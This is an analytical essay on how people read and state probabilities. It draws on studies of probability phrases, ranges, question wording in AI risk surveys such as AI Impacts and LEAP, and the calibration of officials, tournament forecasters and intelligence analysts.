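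Ho and colleagues found a similar mismatch among professionals. They built a second scale from the ratings of 34 Canadian intelligence analysts and tested it on 27 British ones. When they set the scale's ranges by averaging the Canadians' rating curves, the ranges contained 79% of the British analysts' judgements, compared with 53% for the official US scale and 56% for the official British one. The two official scales define every phrase differently, and for most phrases the British analysts' readings were closer to the US scale than to the British one.

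On average, the Canadian analysts thought "remote chance" best matched a probability of 23%, slightly more than the 19% they chose for "very unlikely". On the US scale, "remote" means 1% to 5%. A few very high answers probably raised these averages, and the sample was small. Still, if an analyst puts the risk of extinction at 3% and calls it "remote", as the US scale prescribes, even other analysts may think the risk is higher than that.

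### Words, numbers or both

Budescu's team had added percentages to the phrase, and Mandel and Irwin also tested percentages without it. They gave 1,202 adults in the United States and Canada an invented intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. Most first saw NATO's probability scale, on which "likely" means 60% to 90% and "unlikely" means 10% to 40%. Depending on the group, the forecast then used the word "likely", the word with its range, or only the range to describe the chance that half of the civilians would survive. Other participants read that this was unlikely, or read about half of the civilians dying. Everyone estimated the probability that the analyst had in mind.

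These are the results for participants who had seen the full scale:

| Measure | Phrase only | Phrase and range | Range only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate falls inside NATO's band | 40% | 69% | 69% |
| Average distance from the middle of the band | 20.6 points | 14.1 points | 15.0 points |
| Average share of the participant's own range inside the band | 40% | 72% | 75% |
| Best estimate between 49% and 51% | 37% | 9% | 6% |

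Among people who saw only a phrase, the median answer was close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". About one in nine of them gave roughly 50% as the lowest, highest and best estimate. Mandel and Irwin suspect that some people can't translate a probability phrase into a number. Some participants may also have taken the 50% from the forecast itself, which was about half of the civilians and contained no other number. When the researchers left out everyone who had answered about 50%, the ranges still did better than the phrases.

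Adding the phrase to the range made no difference. In an earlier experiment by Knapp and colleagues, people overestimated the risks of a cancer treatment when they read "up to 1 in 10", and overestimated them much more when they also read "common". Ho and colleagues still recommend combining words and numbers where the evidence doesn't justify numbers alone, partly because readers differ in which they prefer. That difference may be a good reason to include the word, but neither experiment suggests that Jack Clark's "likely chance (60%+)" is easier to understand than "60% or more".

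Participants who saw only a phrase such as "likely" seemed to think they had understood the analyst about as precisely as those who saw "60% to 90%" did, though they were wrong much more often. On average, the lowest and highest probabilities that participants thought the analyst might have meant were about 32 percentage points apart, and this gap didn't differ significantly between the groups.

Mandel and Irwin's results favour "60% to 90%" over "likely", but almost a third of the people who saw a range gave a best estimate outside it. The study didn't test single percentages or any probability below 10%, so the results don't show whether readers can tell 3% from 0.38%.

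### What readers see inside a range

Readers who know only the endpoints of a range must guess which values in it are most likely. Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, ran three studies of these guesses. Participants saw only the ranges and chose between three descriptions: all values are equally likely, values near the middle are more likely, or values near the ends are more likely. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, most people chose one of the first two, in roughly equal numbers, and people who were good with numbers tended to favour the middle. A few chose the ends. The answers were similar whether the range was for a quantity, such as a temperature, or for the probability of an event.

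Both common readings centre on the midpoint, which can be far from what a forecaster means when the range covers very small probabilities. For example, the middle half of the XPT's AI experts put the risk of extinction between 0.25% and 12%. Someone who saw only that range and used either common reading would centre on about 6%, twice the experts' median. The less common third reading would be correct for a forecaster torn between two theories that imply opposite ends of the range. Participants were less likely to use the first or third reading when they also saw a best estimate and a confidence level. Forecasters who publish a range can therefore help readers by including their best estimate.

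Some readers focus on the top of the range. In an early experiment, Johnson and Slovic told a group of Americans that a chemical in drinking water most likely gave people a one-in-a-million risk of cancer, but that the risk could be as low as zero or as high as ten in a million. About half of them thought the highest figure was correct, as *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* recounts. Johnson and Slovic also found that people saw a risk as greater when they read a range rather than a single estimate. Han and colleagues found something similar, though *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions* notes that another team got mixed results. If readers of AI forecasts behave like the people in the water experiment, "0.25% to 12%" will alarm many of them more than "3%" would.

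Readers' motives can also affect which values in a range they consider likely. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) found this in two studies. For example, Americans' opinions on climate change and gun laws influenced how they read ranges on those subjects. The effect remained after the researchers allowed for numeracy and reasoning skill, so a lack of ability did not fully explain it. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* found that numerate people made smaller errors overall, but that their errors were as biased towards their own attitudes as those of less numerate people. A graph showing which values were more likely reduced the effect in Dieckmann's studies and in one case removed it. Without such a graph, a worried reader and a sceptic could each find support for their view in the same range of "1% to 20%".

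Admitting doubt may not earn a forecaster the respect that advocates of ranges hope for. Johnson found that many people attribute experts' uncertainty about a risk to self-interest or incompetence. But van der Bles and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, warn against general conclusions, noting that researchers have studied reactions to uncertainty about the future fairly well but have much less evidence, with mixed results, on uncertainty that comes from gaps in knowledge. Forecasts of AI risk involve both kinds. Experiments on comprehension can't settle the question of trust either, because a reader could understand a range perfectly and trust its author less for giving it.

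### Security officials who read numbers

The concern about false authority is mainly about how officials act on a number. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) studied 407 national security officials taking advanced military courses. Most were US officers, typically lieutenant colonels or colonels. The study tested three predictions based on this concern: that percentages would make officials more willing to support a proposed action, strengthen their support for promising plans and opposition to poor ones, and make them less willing to wait for more information.

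In the first experiment, 208 of the officials read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. A random half read probability phrases and the rest read percentages. For example, the hostages were either "likely" to be at a compound in Syria or had a "65 percent chance" of being there. The officials rated their support for acting, and for waiting, on scales from 1 to 7. Another 199 officials read only one version of the hostage scenario, and 1,458 people recruited online read all three scenarios.

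| Group | Change in support for acting when readers saw percentages |
|---|---|
| 208 officials, three scenarios | −0.10 (*p* = 0.49) |
| 199 officials, hostage scenario only | −0.81 (*p* < 0.001) |
| 1,458 online participants, three scenarios | −0.45 (*p* < 0.001) |

(The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the format had no effect.) None of the three predictions held. Percentages didn't raise support overall, even for the promising plans. Readers who saw percentages were also more willing to wait for information, and among the 199 officials, average support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

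These results are evidence against the idea that numbers make officials reckless, but weaker evidence that numbers make them cautious. In the main group of officials, the overall drop in support was small enough to be due to chance. Each scenario had an optimistic, a neutral and a pessimistic version, and of the nine versions, only the neutral hostage rescue showed a clear drop. The 199 officials read only that version, so the evidence that numbers make officials more cautious comes almost entirely from one story.

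The percentages in that story may also have made the mission sound worse than the phrases did. The researchers replaced "likely" with 65%, "very likely" with 80% and "unlikely" with 35%. A review by Mosteller and Youtz, which the researchers use elsewhere in their paper, found that people typically read these phrases as 69%, 85% and 16%. If the officials read them the same way, the percentages made the mission seem less likely to succeed and more than twice as likely to hurt civilians. That would be a good reason to support it less, regardless of how they felt about numbers in general.

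Every participant also read a warning that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. Such a warning could stop readers from trusting a percentage too much, and many news reports quote AI risk figures without one. Friedman and colleagues don't know whether the extra caution came from more careful thought or from a dislike of basing decisions on numbers.

The experiment also doesn't show which AI policies a percentage would discourage, because it is unclear which ones officials would see as cautious. In the scenarios, the risky choice was to send in soldiers or drones. An official who reads that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction might think it risky to let companies keep developing it, or risky to restrict an industry because of a guess.

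### Security officials who write numbers

The second experiment tested people who give probabilities. The 208 officials and another 1,561 online participants answered 35 questions, 30 about facts and five about future events. For example, they estimated the chance that Russia's economy had grown in 2014 and the chance that Syria's president Bashar al-Assad would be dead or out of the country within six months. A random half answered in percentages, and the others chose from seven phrases. Friedman's 2018 study of precision lacked this comparison because everyone in it had given percentages.

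To score the phrases, the researchers replaced each one with the average percentage people gave within that phrase's band on the same question. They rounded the percentages to the same averages. This made the comparison fair, but it also removed any advantage people could have gained from distinguishing 2% from 10%.

Those who answered in percentages did worse, with Brier scores 14% higher among the officials and 11% higher among the online participants. These figures depend partly on the probability assigned to each phrase, because someone who picks "remote" may mean a much smaller probability than the scale assigns to it. When the researchers converted the phrases to probabilities in two other ways, the gap shrank to between 6% and 8% for the officials and to 4% or 5% for the online participants.

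Officials who used percentages were less accurate than those who used phrases, mainly because they were too certain. Their answers were on average 26 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 19 for those who used phrases. The difference in accuracy disappeared when the researchers allowed for percentages being less accurate the more extreme they were. The difference was also concentrated among the least accurate people. Leaving out the least accurate quarter reduced it to 5% for officials and 3% for the online group, and there was no significant difference among the more accurate half.

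This is consistent with the 2018 study, in which rounding made superforecasters' extreme forecasts less accurate but often improved other people's. Percentages let skilled forecasters make finer distinctions, but they also make it easy for careless ones to write 1% or 99%. Friedman and colleagues still favour numbers on balance, because an hour of training can greatly reduce overconfidence and the worst performers in their research were probably less careful than professional analysts. An official who asks untrained AI experts for percentages should therefore expect answers that are clearer than probability phrases but perhaps too extreme.

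### Lina Khan's 15%

Lina Khan gave her p(doom) as 15% while she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor report that she considered herself a techno-optimist because the figure was only 15%, which bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if the figure were about a thousand times lower, roughly 0.015%.

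Khan presumably knew what 15% means as a probability and would have no trouble with a test like Mandel and Irwin's. She and the experts disagreed about whether 15% is small, which depends partly on what one compares it with. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of around 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, and 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Compared with these, 15% looks moderate, but it is five times the XPT experts' median for extinction by AI and about 40 times the superforecasters'. If "doom" means the death of everyone alive, a 15% chance amounts to 1.2 billion expected deaths.

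But Khan may not have meant extinction. As Axios points out, some people use "doom" for the collapse of civilisation or for humanity losing control of society, so a listener who understands the percentage can still misjudge how bad the predicted outcome is.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the example shows that the numbers achieve little. In their view, experts turn vague fears into precise-looking figures, and policymakers then turn the figures back into vague fears. They prefer a blunt statement in words, even one they disagree with, such as the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Yet the number exposed the disagreement. If Khan had said only that she was a techno-optimist, the experts would probably have assumed she thought the risk was negligible.

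Forecasters could try to prevent such surprises by labelling their estimates "high" or "low". *Making sense of uncertainty* (2012) tested labels like these and found that they can draw attention to uncertainty that readers might miss in a more complex numerical display. But some participants gave the labels so much weight that they made choices at odds with their own values. A label also conveys the forecaster's opinion of how much risk is acceptable, and Khan and the experts disagreed about that.

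An official can judge how large a probability is by comparing it with the threshold for a particular decision. For example, if a measure is worth its cost at any probability above 5%, Khan's 15% is three times the threshold, and calling the figure optimistic doesn't change the decision.

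## How the wording of a question changes the number

Even a reader who understands "10%" exactly as the forecaster meant it learns little if the forecaster would have answered "1%" to a slightly different question. Survey researchers check for this by giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. The groups hold much the same opinions, so a large difference between their answers must come from the wording. In such tests, changing the wording of questions about AI has shifted forecast dates by decades and, in one survey of the public, changed the estimated risk of extinction by a factor of nearly a million.

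### A year or a probability

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In 2023, 2,778 researchers estimated when AI would reach various milestones. Half gave the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, which AI Impacts calls the "fixed-probabilities" format. The other half gave the probability that a milestone would be feasible within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years (the "fixed-years" format).

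Someone with a settled belief should give matching answers whether she is asked for a number of years or a probability. If she thinks a milestone has a 50% chance of being feasible within 20 years, she should answer "20 years" when asked how long it will take for the chance to reach 50%, and "50%" when asked how likely the milestone is to be feasible within 20 years.

The two halves of the sample gave different dates for the milestone "high-level machine intelligence", which means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. This was about 2040 (17 years away) for people who had given years and about 2057 (34 years away) for people who had given probabilities. The survey's published date of 2047 combines both groups. Sarma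 and colleagues say that framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years, slightly less than the 17-year difference here.

The gap also appears in the raw answers, which Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, so the curves didn't create it. Among respondents who gave years, the median 50% date was 20 years ahead. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance was 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40 years. Narrower milestones show the same pattern. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 was 50%, but about 85% of people who gave years put the 50% date in 2043 or earlier.

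Grace and colleagues found the same effect in 2016 and 2022 but don't explain it. One possibility is that people without a firm view pick a moderate-sounding number, such as 20 years in one format or 30% in the other, and these numbers imply different forecasts. Another is that people asked to name a 90% date feel they must accept that such a date exists. A sceptic can answer "5%" for every period in the fixed-years format, but in the other format she has to invent a very distant date. A few people did this, as shown by the mean answer for the 90% date, which was about 457,000 years, compared with a median of 50.

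### Every task or every occupation

Changing the description of the milestone had an even larger effect. Some respondents answered questions about "full automation of labor" instead of high-level machine intelligence, meaning that for every occupation, machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions excluded cases in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". In 2023 the 50% date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task, and 2116 for full automation of labor, which covers every occupation.

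The dates for high-level machine intelligence and full automation should be close together. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation. Full automation should therefore be feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence, and its probability by any given year should be at least as high. Yet in the fixed-years format, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for every task and 2% for every occupation. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted herself, but the group's two forecasts can't both be right.

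Grace and colleagues don't know what accounts for the gap, but the questions differed in other ways. Only people who answered about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. This can hardly explain the whole gap. The average chance of automation within 20 years was 34.7% for tasks and 12.3% for occupations. Even if a disruption made automation impossible, respondents would need to put its chance at about 65% to explain the gap.

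People who answered about occupations had also just made forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable and estimated when that would happen. Someone who has just thought about such an occupation may well give a later date for all jobs. Others may have overlooked the instruction about adoption. Sarma and colleagues appear to have overlooked it too, because they write that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment".

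The occupation question may also have meant different things to different people. Adamczewski found that respondents' forecasts for 2080 and 2100 formed one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The average of such answers can reach 50% in 2116 even if few respondents would have chosen that date.

Readers mostly hear about the earlier date, the one for tasks. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), AI Impacts had likewise based its headline forecast on the question about tasks, acknowledging that it was "biasedly not including" the answers about full automation.

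Adamczewski would treat the two questions as versions of the same one and weight them equally. With his other changes to the analysis, this puts the 50% date at 2073. A single date makes it harder for people to quote whichever result suits them, but it depends on weighting both versions equally, and a third version with a different answer would change the date. Adamczewski recommends publishing the separate results too, and admits that purists might call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable".

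### Four rounds of the survey

AI Impacts collected answers for its latest round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The figures for that round come from a news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), and the response rate for 2016 comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap in years |
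|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Both dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. Respondents answered the same two questions in both years, so the wording can't explain the change. Even the longer of the two 2023 estimates for high-level machine intelligence, 34 years, was shorter than the combined estimate of 37 years from 2022. The surveys are therefore better evidence of a shift in researchers' expectations than of the dates they expect.

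The low response rates could also bias the results if the people who answered had unusual opinions. AI Impacts paid participants in the 2022 and 2023 rounds and revealed little about the content in advance, so that people with strong views on AI wouldn't be especially likely to take part. In 2023, most groups the researchers compared responded at similar rates, and only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI. The sample is therefore unlikely to consist mostly of people who were already very worried about AI, but the views of the 85% who didn't respond remain unknown. The 2024 sample probably also includes too few researchers at leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its contacts.

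### Four questions about extinction

The answers about extinction in the 2023 survey varied much less with the wording. Every respondent was asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Most also answered one of three more direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

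| What respondents gave a probability for | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing it | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

AI Impacts' *FAQ* uses this agreement to defend the result against the charge that it depends on one badly worded question. The defence is reasonable for these four wordings, but there is a small inconsistency among the answers. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so an outcome caused that way can't be more probable than one caused by AI in any way, but the median for loss of control was twice as high. People may find a catastrophe easier to imagine, and so more likely, when the question describes how it would happen.

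The medians exaggerate this difference, however. Many people answer with round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a few more respondents choose the higher figure. The share who gave at least 10% was 47% when the question covered any cause and 51% when it was about loss of control. With 1,321 and 661 respondents, this four-point gap could easily be due to chance.

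The same caution applies to changes over time. According to Portfolio, the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment from any cause doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Over the three direct questions together, 51% of the 2024 respondents gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached that level. It would be wrong to conclude that researchers' fears had doubled.

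All three direct questions cover permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so these figures can't be compared directly with the XPT experts' median of 3%, which was for extinction alone by 2100.

Comparisons between separate surveys are even harder to interpret. The organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% before the event. The adapted question added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded", and people chose from ranges such as 40–60% instead of writing a number. The audience had also chosen to attend an event on AI risk, and they answered more than two years after the AI Impacts survey. Because people weren't randomly assigned to the two versions, the effect of the wording can't be separated from the other differences.

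### Percentages and odds

All four AI Impacts questions asked for percentages. The XPT's organisers tested a different format on members of the public and found a much larger effect. Grace and colleagues report that college graduates' estimates of existential risks from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked, and were far lower when people saw example odds of unlikely events. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million, which could decide whether a government that compares costs and benefits treats the risk as an emergency or ignores it.

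In a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT results, one reader suggested that percentages lead people to choose numbers between 1 and 99. Someone who wants to say "one in a million" as a percentage has to write 0.0001%, which few people do. Odds make it as easy to write "1 in 1,000,000" as "1 in 100". The reader thought that some people believe only that extinction is "possible, but extremely unlikely" and give very different numbers depending on the format. If so, they believed neither number before they saw the question.

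The examples may have contributed more to the difference than the odds format did, so the experiment doesn't show that the format alone caused it. Someone who has just read the odds of several rare events may think a similarly small answer is expected. Another commenter proposed giving one group percentages with rare examples, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and another group odds with common examples, such as a 1 in 2 chance of tails. Researchers could separate the effects with four groups, one for each combination of format and examples. The result also doesn't show that the lower estimates were more accurate. The examples may have corrected the estimates of people who rarely think about small probabilities, or biased those of people who would otherwise have considered AI on its merits.

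For policy, it matters more whether experts would react in the same way. An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected it to be smaller in the tournament, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reader who had raised the issue replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous, perhaps a thousandfold reduction for superforecasters and a ten-thousandfold reduction for experts. With those invented figures, the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by AI would become about 1 in 260,000 and the AI experts' 3% about 1 in 330,000, which would almost eliminate the gap that remained between the groups after months of debate.

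Grace and colleagues also think that expertise and quantitative training may protect AI researchers from the effect. They add that respondents who had thought more about the risks of AI gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, whereas one might expect practice with small probabilities to lower them. This is only indirect evidence, because people who already find AI dangerous are more likely to think about its risks. Giving randomly chosen experts the odds format would be a much better test.

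### A vote share reported as a probability

A researcher can also change what a number means after people have given it. In an early round of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. The moderate scenario falls between the two. The institute asked panelists to predict "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in December 2030 as the closest match to reality.

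The average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match and 28% would choose the slow one. The institute first reported these figures as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of slow progress. A reader objected that this wording didn't mention the closest match. A panelist may choose the rapid scenario because it fits better than the other two, even if AI has not developed the cure for cancer included in its description. The 23% is therefore not the probability that everything in the description will happen.

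The reader then noticed a more serious problem. Panelists had predicted shares of a vote. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think she has a 90% chance of winning, and nobody can work out the 90% from the 55%. The same is true of LEAP's scenarios. One panelist might be certain that the 2030 vote will be 28% slow, 49% moderate and 23% rapid. Another might think there is a 23% chance that AI will advance so dramatically that everybody chooses the rapid scenario, and that otherwise nobody will. Both could answer "23%" for the rapid scenario, but the first sees no chance that it will win the vote and the second sees a 23% chance.

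If panelists gave the average share they expected, their answer can be read as the probability that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will choose the rapid scenario. This differs from the probability of rapid progress because it also depends on how much panelists will disagree about what has happened.

titotal, who later published a full explanation of the error, agreed with the criticism and discussed it with the institute. The institute corrected both its report and its online summary, which now say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. The correction makes the description accurate but can't recover the probabilities that panelists would have given if asked. LEAP's later question about AGI avoids the problem, because a majority of panelists either will or won't agree that AGI exists, and a forecaster can give that a probability.

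### Checks on wording

Assigning people to different question formats at random is an especially useful way for surveys to reduce these problems, because it shows how large the effect of the format is. Readers of the 2023 AI Impacts survey would learn more from seeing the dates for the two formats, 2040 and 2057, next to the combined date of 2047, since a larger sample would make each date more precise but wouldn't close the gap between them. Random assignment doesn't show which format produces better forecasts, though, and the average of the two could be too early or too late.

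Publishing the exact question allowed an outsider to find the LEAP error, and it lets readers see that AI Impacts asked about disempowerment as well as extinction. It doesn't stop people from answering "5%" just because the question asked for a percentage.

Researchers can test whether the wording produced an answer by asking the same person in more than one way and showing her any conflict. If she gives extinction a 3% chance, they could tell her that this is about 1 in 33, or slightly less likely than five heads in a row from a fair coin. If she says 1 in 20 million, they could tell her that this is a little less likely than 24 heads in a row. If she then keeps her answer, she probably already believed something close to it. If she switches from one figure to the other, her original number mostly came from the format. The same method would work for dates. Researchers could ask people who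 expect machines to do every task by 2047 which occupation would still need a human after that.

A person who notices that she answered "5%" in one format and "1 in 20 million" in another can make her answers consistent by keeping either one, and her choice may depend on which she gave first. For milestones that AI reaches within a few years, researchers can compare the formats by scoring the answers against what happened. They can't do this for extinction, so even a perfectly consistent expert's estimate may depend on which question she was asked first.

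## How well calibrated people are when they state probabilities and intervals

An expert can answer every version of a question consistently and still be wrong more often than her probabilities imply. Researchers measure calibration by asking questions whose answers they can check, such as the current level of military spending or the result of next month's election. Most people are too certain, an error that psychologists call overprecision. The size of the error varies greatly between studies, and one group of professional analysts was not certain enough.

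### A survey of security officials

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed 63,130 probability judgements by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The participants took surveys during advanced military courses between 2015 and 2023. In each survey, they estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they rated at 90% were true only about 58% of the time. When they answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

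The officials' average Brier score was 0.280. Someone who answered "50%" to every question would have scored 0.25, which is better than 68% of the officials did. The statements they considered more likely were true more often, but they lost the benefit of this knowledge by being too certain. Suppose an official gives 90% to 100 statements, of which 57 are true. Her average Brier score is 0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81, or 0.354. If she had said 60% each time, it would have been 0.246. Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had attached less certainty to every answer.

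The officials also tended to give too high a probability to whichever statement they read. Friedman tested this by, for example, asking some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers shouldn't add up to more than 100%, but across 280 such questions they came to 110%. A survey that asks only how likely a disaster is may therefore get a higher probability of disaster than one that asks how likely people are to avoid it.

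Some officials, chosen at random, answered in words instead of numbers. The statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time, while those the other officials rated 95% likely were true 62% of the time. Both groups were far too certain, though Friedman's earlier experiment found that people who give numbers make somewhat larger errors. The officials did even worse on about 2,500 forecasts of future events, but those questions may have been harder.

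Friedman also tested a form of training that took officials two minutes on average. Before the survey, 689 officials read that earlier participants had been overconfident and saw a graph of the results. Their Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for 643 officials who hadn't read it. Almost all of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. The average trained official still did worse than someone who always answered "50%". Because the survey immediately followed the training, it couldn't measure how long the effect lasts.

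These were quick survey answers, not considered professional forecasts. Participants worked alone and were told not to look anything up, and Friedman says the data measure intuition. Quiz writers may also prefer surprising facts, which would make even a sensible person look overconfident. Friedman found the same pattern in virtually every subset of his more than 250 questions, so a few trick questions can't explain it, but a general preference for surprising facts still could.

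### Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project

The volunteers who forecast world events for the Good Judgment Project were much better calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) covers 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 of them made over three years. On average, the volunteers gave a 65.4% probability to the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. That gap of 2.1 percentage points is smaller than the gap of about 9 points in a review of earlier research and 12 in Tetlock's older study of political experts. The data exclude superforecasters' results from the second and third years, so a few exceptional people don't account for the good calibration.

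Friedman compares the volunteers with his officials, and with 775 online workers who took the same survey as one group of officials:

| Group | True when rated at 80% | True when rated at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Security officials | 55% | 62% |
| Online workers | 55% | 55% |
| Good Judgment Project | 75% | 85% |

The project's 85% comes from its first two years. Over three years, Moore and colleagues found that volunteers' forecasts of 95% came true 90% of the time, while their forecasts of 100% came true less often, 84% of the time. Many of the failures were early forecasts that people never revised. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that forecasts of 100% were right about 70% of the time when made in the first fifth of the period a question was open, and about 90% of the time when made in the last fifth.

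Because the project assigned volunteers at random to training and teams, Moore and colleagues could measure what each contributed:

| Group | Average confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training mostly reduced people's confidence, while teamwork mostly made them more accurate. The training, which took about an hour at most, taught volunteers to look for similar past cases, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Its benefits lasted for the whole forecasting year. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that it improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in four years of tournaments. They also review evidence that merely telling people about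 biases does little, which is a reason to doubt that the effects of Friedman's two-minute version would last as long.

Forecasters' ratings of their own expertise were a poor guide to their accuracy. In the second year, volunteers rated their expertise on a five-point scale relative to others answering the same question. The average was 2.44, below the midpoint of 3, so they thought they knew less than their peers, yet they still overestimated how often they would be right. Moore and Healy, in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, treat ranking oneself too highly and overestimating one's own performance as separate errors. An AI researcher who says that others know more may still give probabilities that are too extreme.

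### Underconfident analysts in Canada

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examines 1,514 forecasts from real intelligence work. Between 2005 and 2011, fifteen analysts in a Canadian government unit covering the Middle East and Africa attached probabilities to these forecasts in internal versions of their reports. Outside experts later judged what had happened. The analysts had put the probability on the correct side of 50% in 94% of the forecasts. Their average Brier score was 0.074, whereas giving the base rate every time would have scored 0.240.

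These analysts were underconfident. On average, their probabilities were about 8 percentage points too close to 50%. Mandel and Barnes found that they could correct most of the error by raising the odds of each forecast to the power of 2.2. A forecast of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, which become about 11 to 1, or 92%. They also tried a simpler correction that used only the unit's own scale, in which 75% became 90% and 90% became 100%. It improved calibration almost as much, but a single miss among the new forecasts of 100% would carry an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. Mandel and Barnes warn other organisations not to copy the correction without checking their own record. It would have worsened the calibration of Friedman's officials, whose probabilities needed to move towards 50%.

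The 1,514 forecasts exclude the roughly 20% of numerical forecasts that had unclear outcomes, often because of loose wording, and another set that used words such as "could" instead of a number. The Brier score rose to 0.090 when Mandel and Barnes counted unclear outcomes as partly right or wrong, and to 0.097 when they instead treated the vague forecasts as 50%, but both scores are still very good.

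The analysts' forecasts may have been easier than the tournament's. One example in the study gives a 10% chance that either of two countries will decide to start a war within six months. IARPA, which wrote the tournament's questions, regarded events with a chance below 10% or above 90% as too easy. Mandel and Barnes reply that the analysts were more underconfident on forecasts that experts rated as harder, whereas people are usually overconfident on hard questions. A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 2,013 forecasts written in words and again found good calibration with some underconfidence. It found no support for easy topics being the main reason. But "harder" means harder than the unit's other forecasts, so the results don't show how the analysts would have done on IARPA's questions.

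Other intelligence forecasts have been less well calibrated. Friedman cites a study which found that 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in US intelligence estimates were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. Another study found that 99 forecasts by US analysts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

### Why the results differ

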